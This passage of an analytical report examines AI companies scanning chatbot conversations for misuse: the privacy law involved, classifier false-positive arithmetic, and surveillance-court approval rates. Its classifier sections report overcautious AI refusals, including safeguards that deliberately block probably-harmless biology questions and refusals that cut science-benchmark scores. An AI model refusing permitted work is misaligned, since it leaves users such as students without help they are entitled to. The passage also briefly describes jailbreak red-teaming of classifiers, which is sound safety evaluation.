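- Independent boards would check that the scanning did not spread to new subjects, and users could sue over improper access or sharing.

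De Mello Barreto presents these as speculation and says they may go further than the law requires. Since *Chatrie*, they look closer to a minimum. The restriction on use would probably protect the student best, because it removes the temptation to search her account for a lesser offence once the pathogen question turns out to be innocent. It would also be the hardest to keep, since few politicians would want to defend it after police had to ignore evidence of a murder.

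### European data protection law

In the European Union, unlike in the United States, the default is that a company may not process personal data without a legal basis. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one for each purpose, and scanning conversations counts as processing. The GDPR applies directly to companies, unlike the human rights rulings on bulk interception, which bind states.

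The most likely legal basis for scanning is "legitimate interests". The company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the user's rights must not outweigh it. Preventing people from using its product for mass killing surely counts as an interest, so most of the argument will be about necessity. If the company could catch the same people by scanning for fewer subjects, or by hiding names from reviewers, it should do so. Conversations that reveal health, religion or sexuality need a further justification, such as explicit consent, and the company can't easily identify them in advance.

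Referrals to police are harder to justify on this basis. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with police to prevent or prosecute crime, because that was unrelated to its business. The GDPR's preamble, however, treats reporting possible crimes in individual cases as a legitimate interest. Companies have safer grounds for processing data when they need to protect someone's life in an emergency or when the law requires them to report.

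Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor. The result is roughly the division in *Rosenow*, a duty to report without a duty to search. It is uncertain how much of a chatbot counts as hosting.

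The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions only where a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the user explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the user can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. A referral to the police is plainly serious enough to be covered, and a ban may be too, for someone who depends on the service for work. The restriction might still apply if a human reviewer approves whatever the software suggests. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a misuse score that reviewers rarely questioned.

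A second set of rules, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of communications and generally forbids anyone but the users from storing or monitoring them without consent. Since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and web email. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot, because the definition of a messaging service refers to exchanges between persons, and the user is talking to software. That reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot in a group chat among friends, because scanning the conversation means scanning the friends' messages to one another.

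In 2021 the EU gave messaging companies a temporary exemption from the directive that let them voluntarily scan for child abuse material. In 2024 it extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. Unless the exemption has been extended again, a company that has scanned private messages since then needs another legal basis. The exemption covered only child sexual abuse, so no company could have used it to search messages for signs of biological or cyber attacks.

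### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, already lets a company report a suspected crime to the authorities on its own initiative. After the Tumbler Ridge killings, the government came under pressure to make such reports compulsory. On 10 June 2026, it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, without that requirement. In *Everything All At Once*, Geist (2026) approves of this choice, arguing that compulsory reporting would have encouraged companies to watch their users more closely.

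The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require each regulated chatbot company to submit a safety plan that includes any criteria it has for notifying the police about a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The plan would also state how many notifications the company had made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The company would have to publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation. The published version would still include the number of notifications, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish.

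A new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and what information to send. The bill's threshold is reasonable grounds to suspect a risk. It does not require the danger to be imminent, so it is lower than the American emergency exception and OpenAI's own standard for violence. The responsible minister would have to start a review within three years of the relevant section taking effect, and every five years after that, and recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

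The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will take the disclosure rule as encouragement to disclose, and that police could then receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The guidelines make this worry more plausible, because a company that ignored official advice and then missed a user who went on to kill someone would struggle to defend its decision.

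Under the bill, companies need not search proactively for harmful content. But if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or kill someone, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. To do that, it has to examine what the user writes. Geist (2026) warned in March, during the debate about extending an earlier bill to chatbots, that spotting dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges. The intrusion could stay small if the model reacted within the conversation and the company kept no separate record, but the bill doesn't require this.

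The bill's other privacy protections are modest. Safety plans may not contain personal information. The Commission must consult the Privacy Commissioner before it issues the police guidelines, and must give reasons if it rejects the advice. Chats that reach the Commission count as confidential only if the company had agreed with the user to keep them confidential. Even then, the Commission may disclose them if it finds that they are relevant to a matter before it and that disclosure is in the public interest. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake.

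The Commission would have three to five full-time members appointed by the cabinet. It could order companies to comply and fine them up to 3% of global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. The cabinet would set by regulation how many users a chatbot needs before the rules apply, and could exempt systems that serve only specified purposes. Geist thinks the bill's definition would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because it covers any system capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, whatever its purpose.

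The bill was still in committee in early December 2026, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, and their culture minister told reporters he was open to "reasonable" changes (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). Most of the argument has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate speech, so the police guidelines may pass with little scrutiny. The guidelines are unlikely before 2028, because the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work, according to government estimates cited by an opposition member of parliament (quoted in Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*).

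## How many innocent users does a search for rare misuse expose?

Software that looks for something very rare will mostly flag people who haven't done it, even if it is good software. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for an uncommon disease. The number of innocent users whose conversations a stranger reads depends on a few quantities, and AI companies publish only some of them.

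### The arithmetic of a rare event

A filter's **sensitivity** is the share of dangerous conversations that it flags. Its **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Its **precision** is the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous. When misuse is rare, a filter with a false-positive rate of only 0.1% can still have a precision close to zero, meaning that almost all the conversations it flags are harmless.

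Bayes' rule gives the connection. If p is the share of all conversations that are dangerous, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate, then:

precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous. These numbers are invented, because no company publishes the real ones. A filter with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags nine of the dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 11,000 is correct. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, each day's flags take about 8,300 hours to review, which is full-time work for more than 1,000 people.

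A second filter with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, applied only to what the first one flagged, would remove 99% of the remaining harmless conversations. That would leave about eight dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones each day, few enough for ten or eleven people to read. But more than 99% of the conversations they read would still be innocent, about 365,000 a year. The two filters together would also miss about two of the 10 dangerous conversations each day.

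The table changes one assumption at a time and shows what remains after both filters.

| Assumption changed | True flags a day | False flags a day | False flags per true one | Reading hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1,000 | 123 | 84 |
| 1 dangerous conversation a day instead of 10 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 1,235 | 83 |
| 1,000 dangerous conversations a day | 810 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 151 |
| Both filters catch every dangerous conversation | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 84 |
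| First filter's false-positive rate is 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 12 | 9 |
| Second filter wrongly passes on 20% of harmless flags instead of 1% | 8 | 20,000 | 2,469 | 1,667 |

Even if a detector caught every case of misuse, the share of flagged users who were actually misusing the system would barely rise. That share depends far more on the false-positive rate and on how rare misuse is, and nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of how rare it is.

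The last row is the main concern in practice. A second filter is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The first filter flagged the microbiology student's question about a pathogen because it resembles a dangerous question, and the second may well flag it for the same reason. The filters would also keep flagging her. If errors were random, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 1% chance of both filters flagging one and sending it to the review queue. In reality, the chance would be almost zero for most people and much higher for a biology student.

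### What classifiers get wrong in real traffic

The best published figures come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which learn from artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested a version aimed at chemical weapons. It raised the share of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, but the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower because this figure represents only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled.

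*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less computation. A probe, which is a simple test of the model's internal activity, screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At those rates, the invented service would have 5.5 million second-stage checks and 50,000 refusals a day.

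The trial did not separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. But if dangerous requests are even roughly as rare as in the example, nearly all the refused requests were harmless, and 0.05% is a fair estimate of the false-positive rate.

The improvement since 2025 is smaller than the main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but they also report 0.073% for their own version of the older design and 0.036% for a two-stage system without the probe. A company can lower its refusal rate by moving the threshold, but the system will then miss more attacks, so a refusal rate means little without a measure of what gets through. The evidence on missed attacks is encouraging. Hired attackers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but no single trick that worked on all eight target questions. However,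 this tests resistance to determined attackers, and the share of truly dangerous conversations that the system catches in ordinary use is unknown.

Newer and more capable models have had much higher rates. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions. The gap is about a hundredfold, although sessions and single queries aren't directly comparable, and these safeguards also covered cyber attacks and attempts to copy the model. Much of the gap was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still finds nothing useful.

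In August, Anthropic changed which biology requests it blocks, and the number of biology blocks fell by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). So the company judged most of the earlier blocks unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, also reports fewer false positives on cybersecurity work, though still more than for the less capable Opus 5.

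The errors fall unevenly across users, which these averages don't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model got 93% right, but only 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. A science student would run into the safeguards far more often than someone who uses the chatbot for recipes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. The student could therefore trigger a block by uploading a published paper, even if she typed nothing suspicious.

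### Blocked answers and suspected people

When Fable 5 blocks a request, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. This is annoying, but nobody has to read the conversation or suspect the user of anything. The rates above measure wrongly blocked answers, so they give only a loose idea of how many people a company wrongly suspects. Some blocks lead to no further action, and one person can cause dozens of them.

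Bans come closer to measuring wrongful suspicion. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, when bans rose to 11.4 million, users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000. The success rate was about 11%, up from 3% in 2025. Anthropic may have become more willing to grant appeals, or it may have become less careful as it banned accounts much faster. Either way, at least 42,000 bans, imposed for any reason, were mistaken.

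The best real example of a search for catastrophic misuse followed an accident at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use stopped the filters from blocking or logging anything. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts for harmful biology, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

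At that rate, the hypothetical service would have about 47 unexplained flags a day, far fewer than the 1,000 in the example. This supports the view that human review is feasible. However, contractors are not typical users, and nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the search missed.

The case also shows how much judging a transcript depends on knowing who wrote it. Many of the 1,197 transcripts probably did contain alarming biology, so flagging them was reasonable based on the text alone. Anthropic could clear most of them because it knew who had written them and why. For an ordinary user, it would have to find that out, perhaps by searching the account.

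Software can take over some of the reading. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its own tests and training for signs that models had had access to the internet, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them all. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about. Signs of internet access, such as web addresses, are much easier to recognise than bad intentions, so a search for dangerous users would probably not work as well.

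### What happened when companies reported in bulk

Police have long experience with the child-abuse reports that companies must send to the CyberTipline. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people from technology companies, law enforcement and civil society. They also spent three days at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the tipline. Many interviewees called the system enormously valuable, and it does lead to rescues and arrests.

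Police officers were overwhelmed by the volume of reports, but their main difficulty was telling which ones mattered. Two reports might each describe one person uploading one image, with nothing to show which would lead nowhere and which would uncover a child in danger. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the study, attributes much of this difficulty to companies that left fields on the form blank or had not trained new staff. Some companies did not tick the box for memes, images that people had shared widely out of outrage or as a bad joke, and officers had to close those reports one by one.

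NCMEC could not simply tell companies what to send, because a court had treated it as part of the government and its instructions might have made the companies government agents. Companies also had to keep reported material for only 90 days, so it was often gone by the time police asked for more. Congress extended the period to a year in May 2024. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) described several improvements within months of the study.

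Misuse monitoring would be harder to do accurately than child-abuse detection, most of which relies on matches to known images. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from such matches and only 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. There is no comparable library of known conversations about building a weapon, so nearly every flag would depend on judgement.

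Kashmir Hill described a serious misjudgement in the New York Times in 2022. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google, whose software flagged them as abuse. Google disabled his account, which held his email, contacts and years of family photographs, and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for his searches, messages and location history, and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account.

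Google's human reviewers repeated the software's mistake because they saw the same picture and did not know about the nurse's request. A further search of his account should have cleared him, but Google found a family video that it also considered suspicious.

Banking is one example of routine reporting. Banks must send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, which received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated from a survey that 72% of investigative staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports, including routine reports of large cash transactions, in their work between 2015 and 2018. But in a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute of its members, which are large banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about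 roughly 4% of its suspicious activity reports.

The banks have an interest in showing that reporting is wasted work, and police may use a report without contacting the bank. Even so, both figures could be right, because investigators can find a huge database useful even when hardly any single report in it matters. That doesn't reassure customers, since the law forbids banks to tell people they have been reported. Banks also have good reason to report too much, because regulators can punish them for a missed report but rarely punish them for an unnecessary one. AI companies with a legal duty to report would probably do the same.

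### People who are never flagged

Monitoring can also affect people the software never flags, if they stop asking questions because someone might be watching. The best-known evidence dates from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American state surveillance.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism over a 32-month period spanning the revelations. He reported in 2016 that views fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's data on 282 search terms in 11 countries and asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the American government fell by a few percent relative to the others.

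The two results differ a lot in size, and other news could explain part of the fall in Wikipedia views. Both also concern a sudden worldwide scandal about state surveillance. A company's classifiers might frighten people less, because the company can't arrest them, or more, because a chat reveals much more than a visit to an encyclopaedia page. If companies become known for calling the police, the Snowden studies will become a better guide to users' reactions.

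### When low precision is acceptable

Safety advocates can accept nearly all of this arithmetic and still defend the search. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of the users affected would be harmless, because a single success by a malicious user could be catastrophic. The danger, though rare, is real. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

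Suppose that, in the invented example, only one in 10,000 of the truly dangerous conversations that reach a reviewer would otherwise have led to an attack. With 123 false flags for every true one, staff would read about 1.2 million innocent conversations for each attack they prevented. If the attack would have killed 50 people, many users would probably accept the chance that a reviewer bound to secrecy might spend five minutes on something they wrote. Far fewer would accept a ban for each of those innocent conversations, and hardly anyone would accept a police visit for each.

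The precision required depends on what happens after a user is flagged. Switching the user to a weaker model can be reasonable even if nearly every flag is wrong, as long as she can carry on with her work. Human review requires higher precision, and an account search requires higher precision still. A referral should require strong evidence about the particular person, even though missing a real attacker could be disastrous.

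Attackers also tend to need many conversations, which gives a company several chances to notice them. In the example, the two filters together miss 19% of dangerous conversations. If their errors were independent, someone who needed three conversations would escape notice less than 1% of the time. A company could then wait for a second or third flag before letting anyone read the account, which would eliminate most random false positives. But here too, errors repeat. A jailbreak that works once will often work again, and a microbiology student will keep asking innocent questions about microbes that can set off the filters.

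## Do surveillance authorisers approve almost everything?

In 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) approved all 250 of the American government's final applications for electronic surveillance, modifying eight. The court looks much stricter in its handling of proposed applications, which the government submits before its lawyers have heard what the judge thinks. Of 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, it granted 157 (61%) as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. Both sets of figures come from a letter to Congress by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

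It matters which count is fairer, because an authoriser who approves every request, whether from a spy agency or an AI company, adds delay without protecting anyone.

### Why the two counts differ

Physical searches explain a little of the difference, because four of the government's 254 final applications did not ask for electronic surveillance. The rest of the difference comes from how the court works, which Reggie Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, described in letters to Congress.

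The government first sends the court a near-final draft of its application. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, often calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge on duty that week reads both documents and forms a preliminary view, which the staff pass on to the government. The government can then add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it.

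The government usually knows whether the judge will approve a final application before filing it. The Justice Department counts only final applications, so its figures leave out most of the negotiation that comes before filing. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which compiles the court's statistics, also counts drafts that the government abandoned after learning that the judge would not grant them. In 2025 the court's total was three higher than the department's, and the court reported three full denials, so those denials were almost certainly abandoned drafts.

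In the court's statistics, a modification is a substantive change to the order the government proposed. The judge might shorten the surveillance, correct the description of a target, tighten the minimisation rules or require regular reports. A partial denial means the judge approved some targets, places or methods but not others. The difference matters to the people under surveillance because a reporting requirement leaves the wiretap in place. In 2025 the court blocked some or all of the requested surveillance in 18 of the 257 cases, or 7%.

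Even this count leaves out some of the court's influence. If the government adds evidence against a target in response to a judge's question, but the wording of the order stays the same, the application still counts as granted without modification. Some of the 157 applications in that group may therefore have improved a good deal before the court granted them.

### The older record

*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2017*, a table compiled by the American privacy group EPIC, shows that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) rejected no applications from 1979 to 2002. In 1997, however, it declined to approve one application as written, and the government asked to withdraw it. In 2002 it approved two applications with changes, but the government appealed and a higher court ordered the FISC to grant both as submitted. The first four rejections in the table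 came in 2003, and in one of those cases the government rewrote its proposed orders and got them approved on the same day.

The Washington Times (2018) reported an often-quoted figure of 21 rejections by the court in the roughly 40 years before 2017. This figure is hard to reproduce. EPIC's table lists only 12 rejections up to the end of 2014, some of them partial. Adding the nine full denials that the court reported for 2016 makes 21, but those nine come from the newer count, which includes abandoned drafts, and the sum leaves out five denials in the second half of 2015. The total therefore seems to mix two methods, and it isn't a reliable baseline for later figures.

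The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 led to the newer count by requiring the courts to publish their own statistics. The first full year was 2016. According to iNFOnews' *US surveillance court denied few monitoring requests in 2016*, the court received 1,752 applications of all kinds, granted 1,378, modified 339, and denied 26 in part and nine in full. In 2017 it received 1,614, granted 1,147, modified 391, and denied 50 in part and 26 in full.

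The share of applications that the court denied in whole or in part more than doubled, from 2.0% in 2016 to 4.7% in 2017. The Washington Times called the 2017 rejections a record, but they can't be compared with those of the previous four decades because Congress changed the reporting rules. Counting in the old way, the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) reported that the court had denied none of the government's 1,349 final applications for surveillance and searches in 2017, even in part.

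The old method also left out most of the modifications. The Federal Bar Association (2016) counts 533 modified applications out of more than 35,000 between 1979 and 2013, or about 1.5%. EPIC's table lists 34 for all of 2013. But Walton found that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters between July and September of that year. His measure is broader, because it includes changes to the information the government supplied as well as to the order. He admitted that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court had caused it, could be "a judgment call". Even so, the older modification figures are close to useless as a measure of how hard the judges were working.

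### Wiretaps and search warrants in ordinary courts

Ordinary American judges refuse even fewer wiretaps than the FISC, though the FISC's secrecy attracts most of the suspicion. Police and prosecutors who want to tap a phone in a criminal case apply to a federal or state judge, again without the target present. The Washington Times (2016) reported that judges refused none of 4,148 requests in 2015. Walton counted five refusals among 13,593 requests from 2008 to 2012. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 wiretaps authorised that year, 873 by federal judges and 862 by state judges, but its summary gives no figure for refusals.

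These totals have the same flaw as the FISC's old ones. Walton wrote that other federal courts also use draft and final applications for wiretaps, so a prosecutor may drop a request after an unpromising conversation, and the statistics don't count it as a refusal.

The most detailed evidence on how judges handle applications comes from search warrants in Utah. Police officers there file applications through an electronic system that records when the judge opens each one and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, Harvard Law Review, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, filed by more than 3,200 officers and reviewed by nearly 120 judges and magistrates.

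Judges approved more than 93% of warrant applications at the first attempt and more than 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges finished one in ten within a minute. This included opening and reading the sworn statement, deciding and, if the judge approved, sending back a warrant that might let officers enter someone's home.

A short review could be adequate for a short, simple document, so the researchers compared review times with the length and complexity of the applications. They concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved. The result held when they checked the explanations judges had offered in interviews, such as routine drink-driving cases, repeated passages and resubmitted applications the judge had already seen. In a random sample of the documents, they found approved warrants that were unconstitutionally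 vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence, or contained important errors the judge had missed.

Members of the Utah judiciary disputed these conclusions in April 2026, according to KSL NewsRadio (2026). Software can record how long a document was open but not how closely anyone read it. The recorded times are more likely to overstate judges' reading time than understate it, because a document can stay open while its reader does something else. Warrant reviews were also short before electronic filing. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings in 1980 and found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds.

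The Utah study also has some evidence in the judges' favour. About 7% of applications, or roughly 2,300, failed at the first attempt, and most of those eventually passed. Some went through several revisions. de Figueiredo and colleagues therefore reject the idea that judges rubber-stamp everything, though they think much of the review is poor.

### Authorisers outside the United States

In Britain, IPCO's Judicial Commissioners refuse few applications, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025). Public authorities obtained just under 360,000 authorisations across all investigatory powers in 2023. That total can't be used to calculate the commissioners' refusal rate, because it includes many routine requests, such as those for phone records, that other officials decide. Under the double lock, a minister should have rejected the weakest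 applications before a commissioner sees them.

The Dutch TIB, too, rules only after a minister has given permission. In France an independent commission, the CNCTR, advises the prime minister, who makes the decision. A French "refusal" is therefore advice, but if the prime minister overrides it, the country's highest administrative court has to settle the matter.

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews a small number of broad authorisations each year to decide whether the minister's reasons for granting them were reasonable. A single authorisation can cover a whole class of intelligence activity for up to a year. Rejecting one would affect far more people than rejecting a search warrant in Utah, and it would lower the approval rate by several percentage points because there are so few, so ranking these countries by their approval rates would be misleading.

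The table includes only figures that share a reasonably clear denominator, except for the British entry. "Counted from the draft" covers applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches under the court's newer method.

| Authoriser | Period | Requests decided | Approved as first submitted | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISC, final applications for electronic surveillance | 2025 | 250 | 242 (97%) | 0 |
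| FISC, counted from the draft | 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| FISC, counted from the draft | 2024 | 307 | 228 (74%) | 0 |
| FISC, counted from the draft | 2017 | 1,372 | 948 (69%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| American judges, criminal wiretaps | 2015 | 4,148 | – | 0 |
| American judges, criminal wiretaps | 2008–2012 | 13,593 | – | 5 (0.04%) |
| Utah judges, electronic search warrants | March 2017–January 2020 | 33,465 | Over 93% | Under 2% |
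| British Judicial Commissioners | 2023 | – | – | "Few" |

### The argument over the rubber stamp

Critics of the FISC see its approval rate as the predictable result of one-sided hearings, where the target has no lawyer to point out what the application leaves out. James Robertson, a former judge of the court, agreed that the one-sided hearings were a weakness. The Federal Bar Association reports that, in his view, a court needs to hear both sides to be well informed.

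Critics also worry that the court is too familiar with the government's lawyers. Walton told Congress in a letter that the court's lawyers spoke to the government every day and sometimes met its lawyers two or three times a week, and at other times only once or twice a month. Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that the letter could support either side, because this contact could be how the court pushes back or a sign that it cooperates too closely with the government's lawyers.

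Conor Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014) is the best-known reply. Clarke cited 11 denials in 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%. He argued that this rate was almost no help in assessing whether the judges were doing their job, because the government chooses which requests to make.

An application takes time and money, and losing one embarrasses lawyers who will face the same judges again, so a rational agency files only when it has a good enough chance of approval. After tens of thousands of applications, the government also has a very good idea of what the court will accept, and when it is unsure, the court tells it in advance.

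Early feedback explains most of the high approval rate. Suppose an agency files whenever the value of an order, multiplied by the chance of getting it, exceeds the cost of applying. If the order is worth 20 times the cost, the agency will file whenever its chance is above 5%. If cost were the only filter, many applications would therefore be refused. But an agency that learns a draft would be refused can fix it or drop it, so nearly every application that reaches the final stage succeeds.

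Clarke tested the theory on other proceedings in which the decision-maker hears only one side. Judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 criminal wiretap requests between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for delayed-notice warrants, which let police search a place and tell the owner later. Connecticut courts granted 90% of one-sided requests for domestic abuse restraining orders, and the American patent office granted 92% of requests to re-examine a patent.

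These comparisons also count against some other explanations. James Carr, another former FISC judge, had argued that the court approved so much because the legal standard was low. Clarke answered that applications for criminal wiretaps and delayed-notice warrants must meet a higher standard and succeed just as often. The same comparison makes it hard to attribute the FISC's approval rate to the politics of its judges, who were mostly Republican appointees.

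Clarke accepts as credible the objection that judges may be too lenient in all these proceedings. His argument removes the approval rate as evidence against the court but supplies no evidence in its favour. A strict court that warned the government off 30 of every 100 drafts and approved the remaining 70 would have the same 100% approval rate as a careless court that approved all 100.

### Testing the two explanations

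The charge that the FISC rubber-stamps the government's drafts is wrong if taken literally, or at least has been since the newer statistics began. In 2025, the court changed, trimmed or rejected 100 of the 257 drafts.

It is less clear how much those changes protected anyone. When Walton released his 24.4% figure, the law professor Stephen Vladeck called it practically useless without a sense of what the court had changed, CIO reported. The newer statistics separate partial denials from modifications, which addresses part of his complaint, but they still group a shorter surveillance period with a new report to the judge.

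A higher modification rate doesn't prove that a court has become stricter either. The FISC altered or rejected about 31% of drafts in 2017, 26% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The judges may have examined drafts more closely in 2025, or the government may have submitted worse ones. Workload doesn't explain the pattern. The court had roughly a fifth as many applications in 2025 as in 2017, but it also had few in 2024, when it changed the smallest share. Clarke's point about selection also applies to modification rates, though less strongly, because they count at least some of the weak drafts.

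His theory fits Utah much less well. Filing there takes little effort. Tech Policy Press argues that having to go and see a judge once discouraged officers from filing weak applications, and that electronic systems have removed this deterrent. The officers are also far less experienced applicants than the Justice Department, each filing about ten applications on average in nearly three years. And the standard is hard to learn because it depends on the judge. Within the same district, some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve than their colleagues, and some took seven times as long.

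Utah's judges approved 93% of warrant applications at the first attempt, although applications that take little effort, inexperienced applicants and unpredictable judges should together produce many refusals. The high rate may be partly because probable cause is an easy standard to meet, and prosecutors check some applications before officers file them. But given the three-minute reviews and the serious mistakes in some approved warrants, leniency is probably a large part of the explanation. The similar approval rates at the FISC and in Utah seem to have different causes, mainly filtering at the FISC and, to a large extent, haste in Utah.

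The critics' demand for an opposing lawyer has been partly tested. Since 2015 the FISC has been able to appoint an outside lawyer, called an amicus curiae, in cases that raise new legal questions. In 2017 it appointed none, but in three matters it told the government that it was considering an appointment. Each time, the government either dropped its proposal or changed it so that it no longer raised a new legal question. The court reported one of the three as modified, one as partly denied and one as fully denied.

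That is a small sample, and the government may simply have wanted to avoid delay. Still, it suggests that an opponent can affect what an agency asks for without appearing in court. In 2024, after a new law encouraged the court to use such lawyers in its annual review of Section 702, the court and its appeal court made seven appointments, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The approval rate for final applications was still 100% in 2025. Clarke had predicted that an occasional opponent in the biggest cases was unlikely to change the overall rate. Judging whether the reform helped will therefore require a different measure.

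### Better ways to judge the reviewers

The simplest improvement is to publish what the authoriser changed. A useful report would state how many targets and days of surveillance the judge cut, and how many requests the applicant dropped after a warning. It would count changes from the first draft, because an agency could otherwise improve its record by settling everything over the telephone. An agency might ask for more than it needs so that the judge has something to cut, but comparing the final order with what the agency later used would help to catch that.

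The time a judge spends on a request is easy to record but hard to interpret. The Utah researchers made it useful by comparing it with the length and complexity of each document. Outsiders can do a similar check on workload. If each member of the TIB reads all of its nearly 100 weekly requests and does nothing else in a 40-hour week, each request gets about 24 minutes. That is eight times the Utah median, but Dutch intelligence requests may also be much longer and more technical. Very short reviews are a good reason to look more closely at a judge's decisions, but they don't show by themselves that any decision was wrong.

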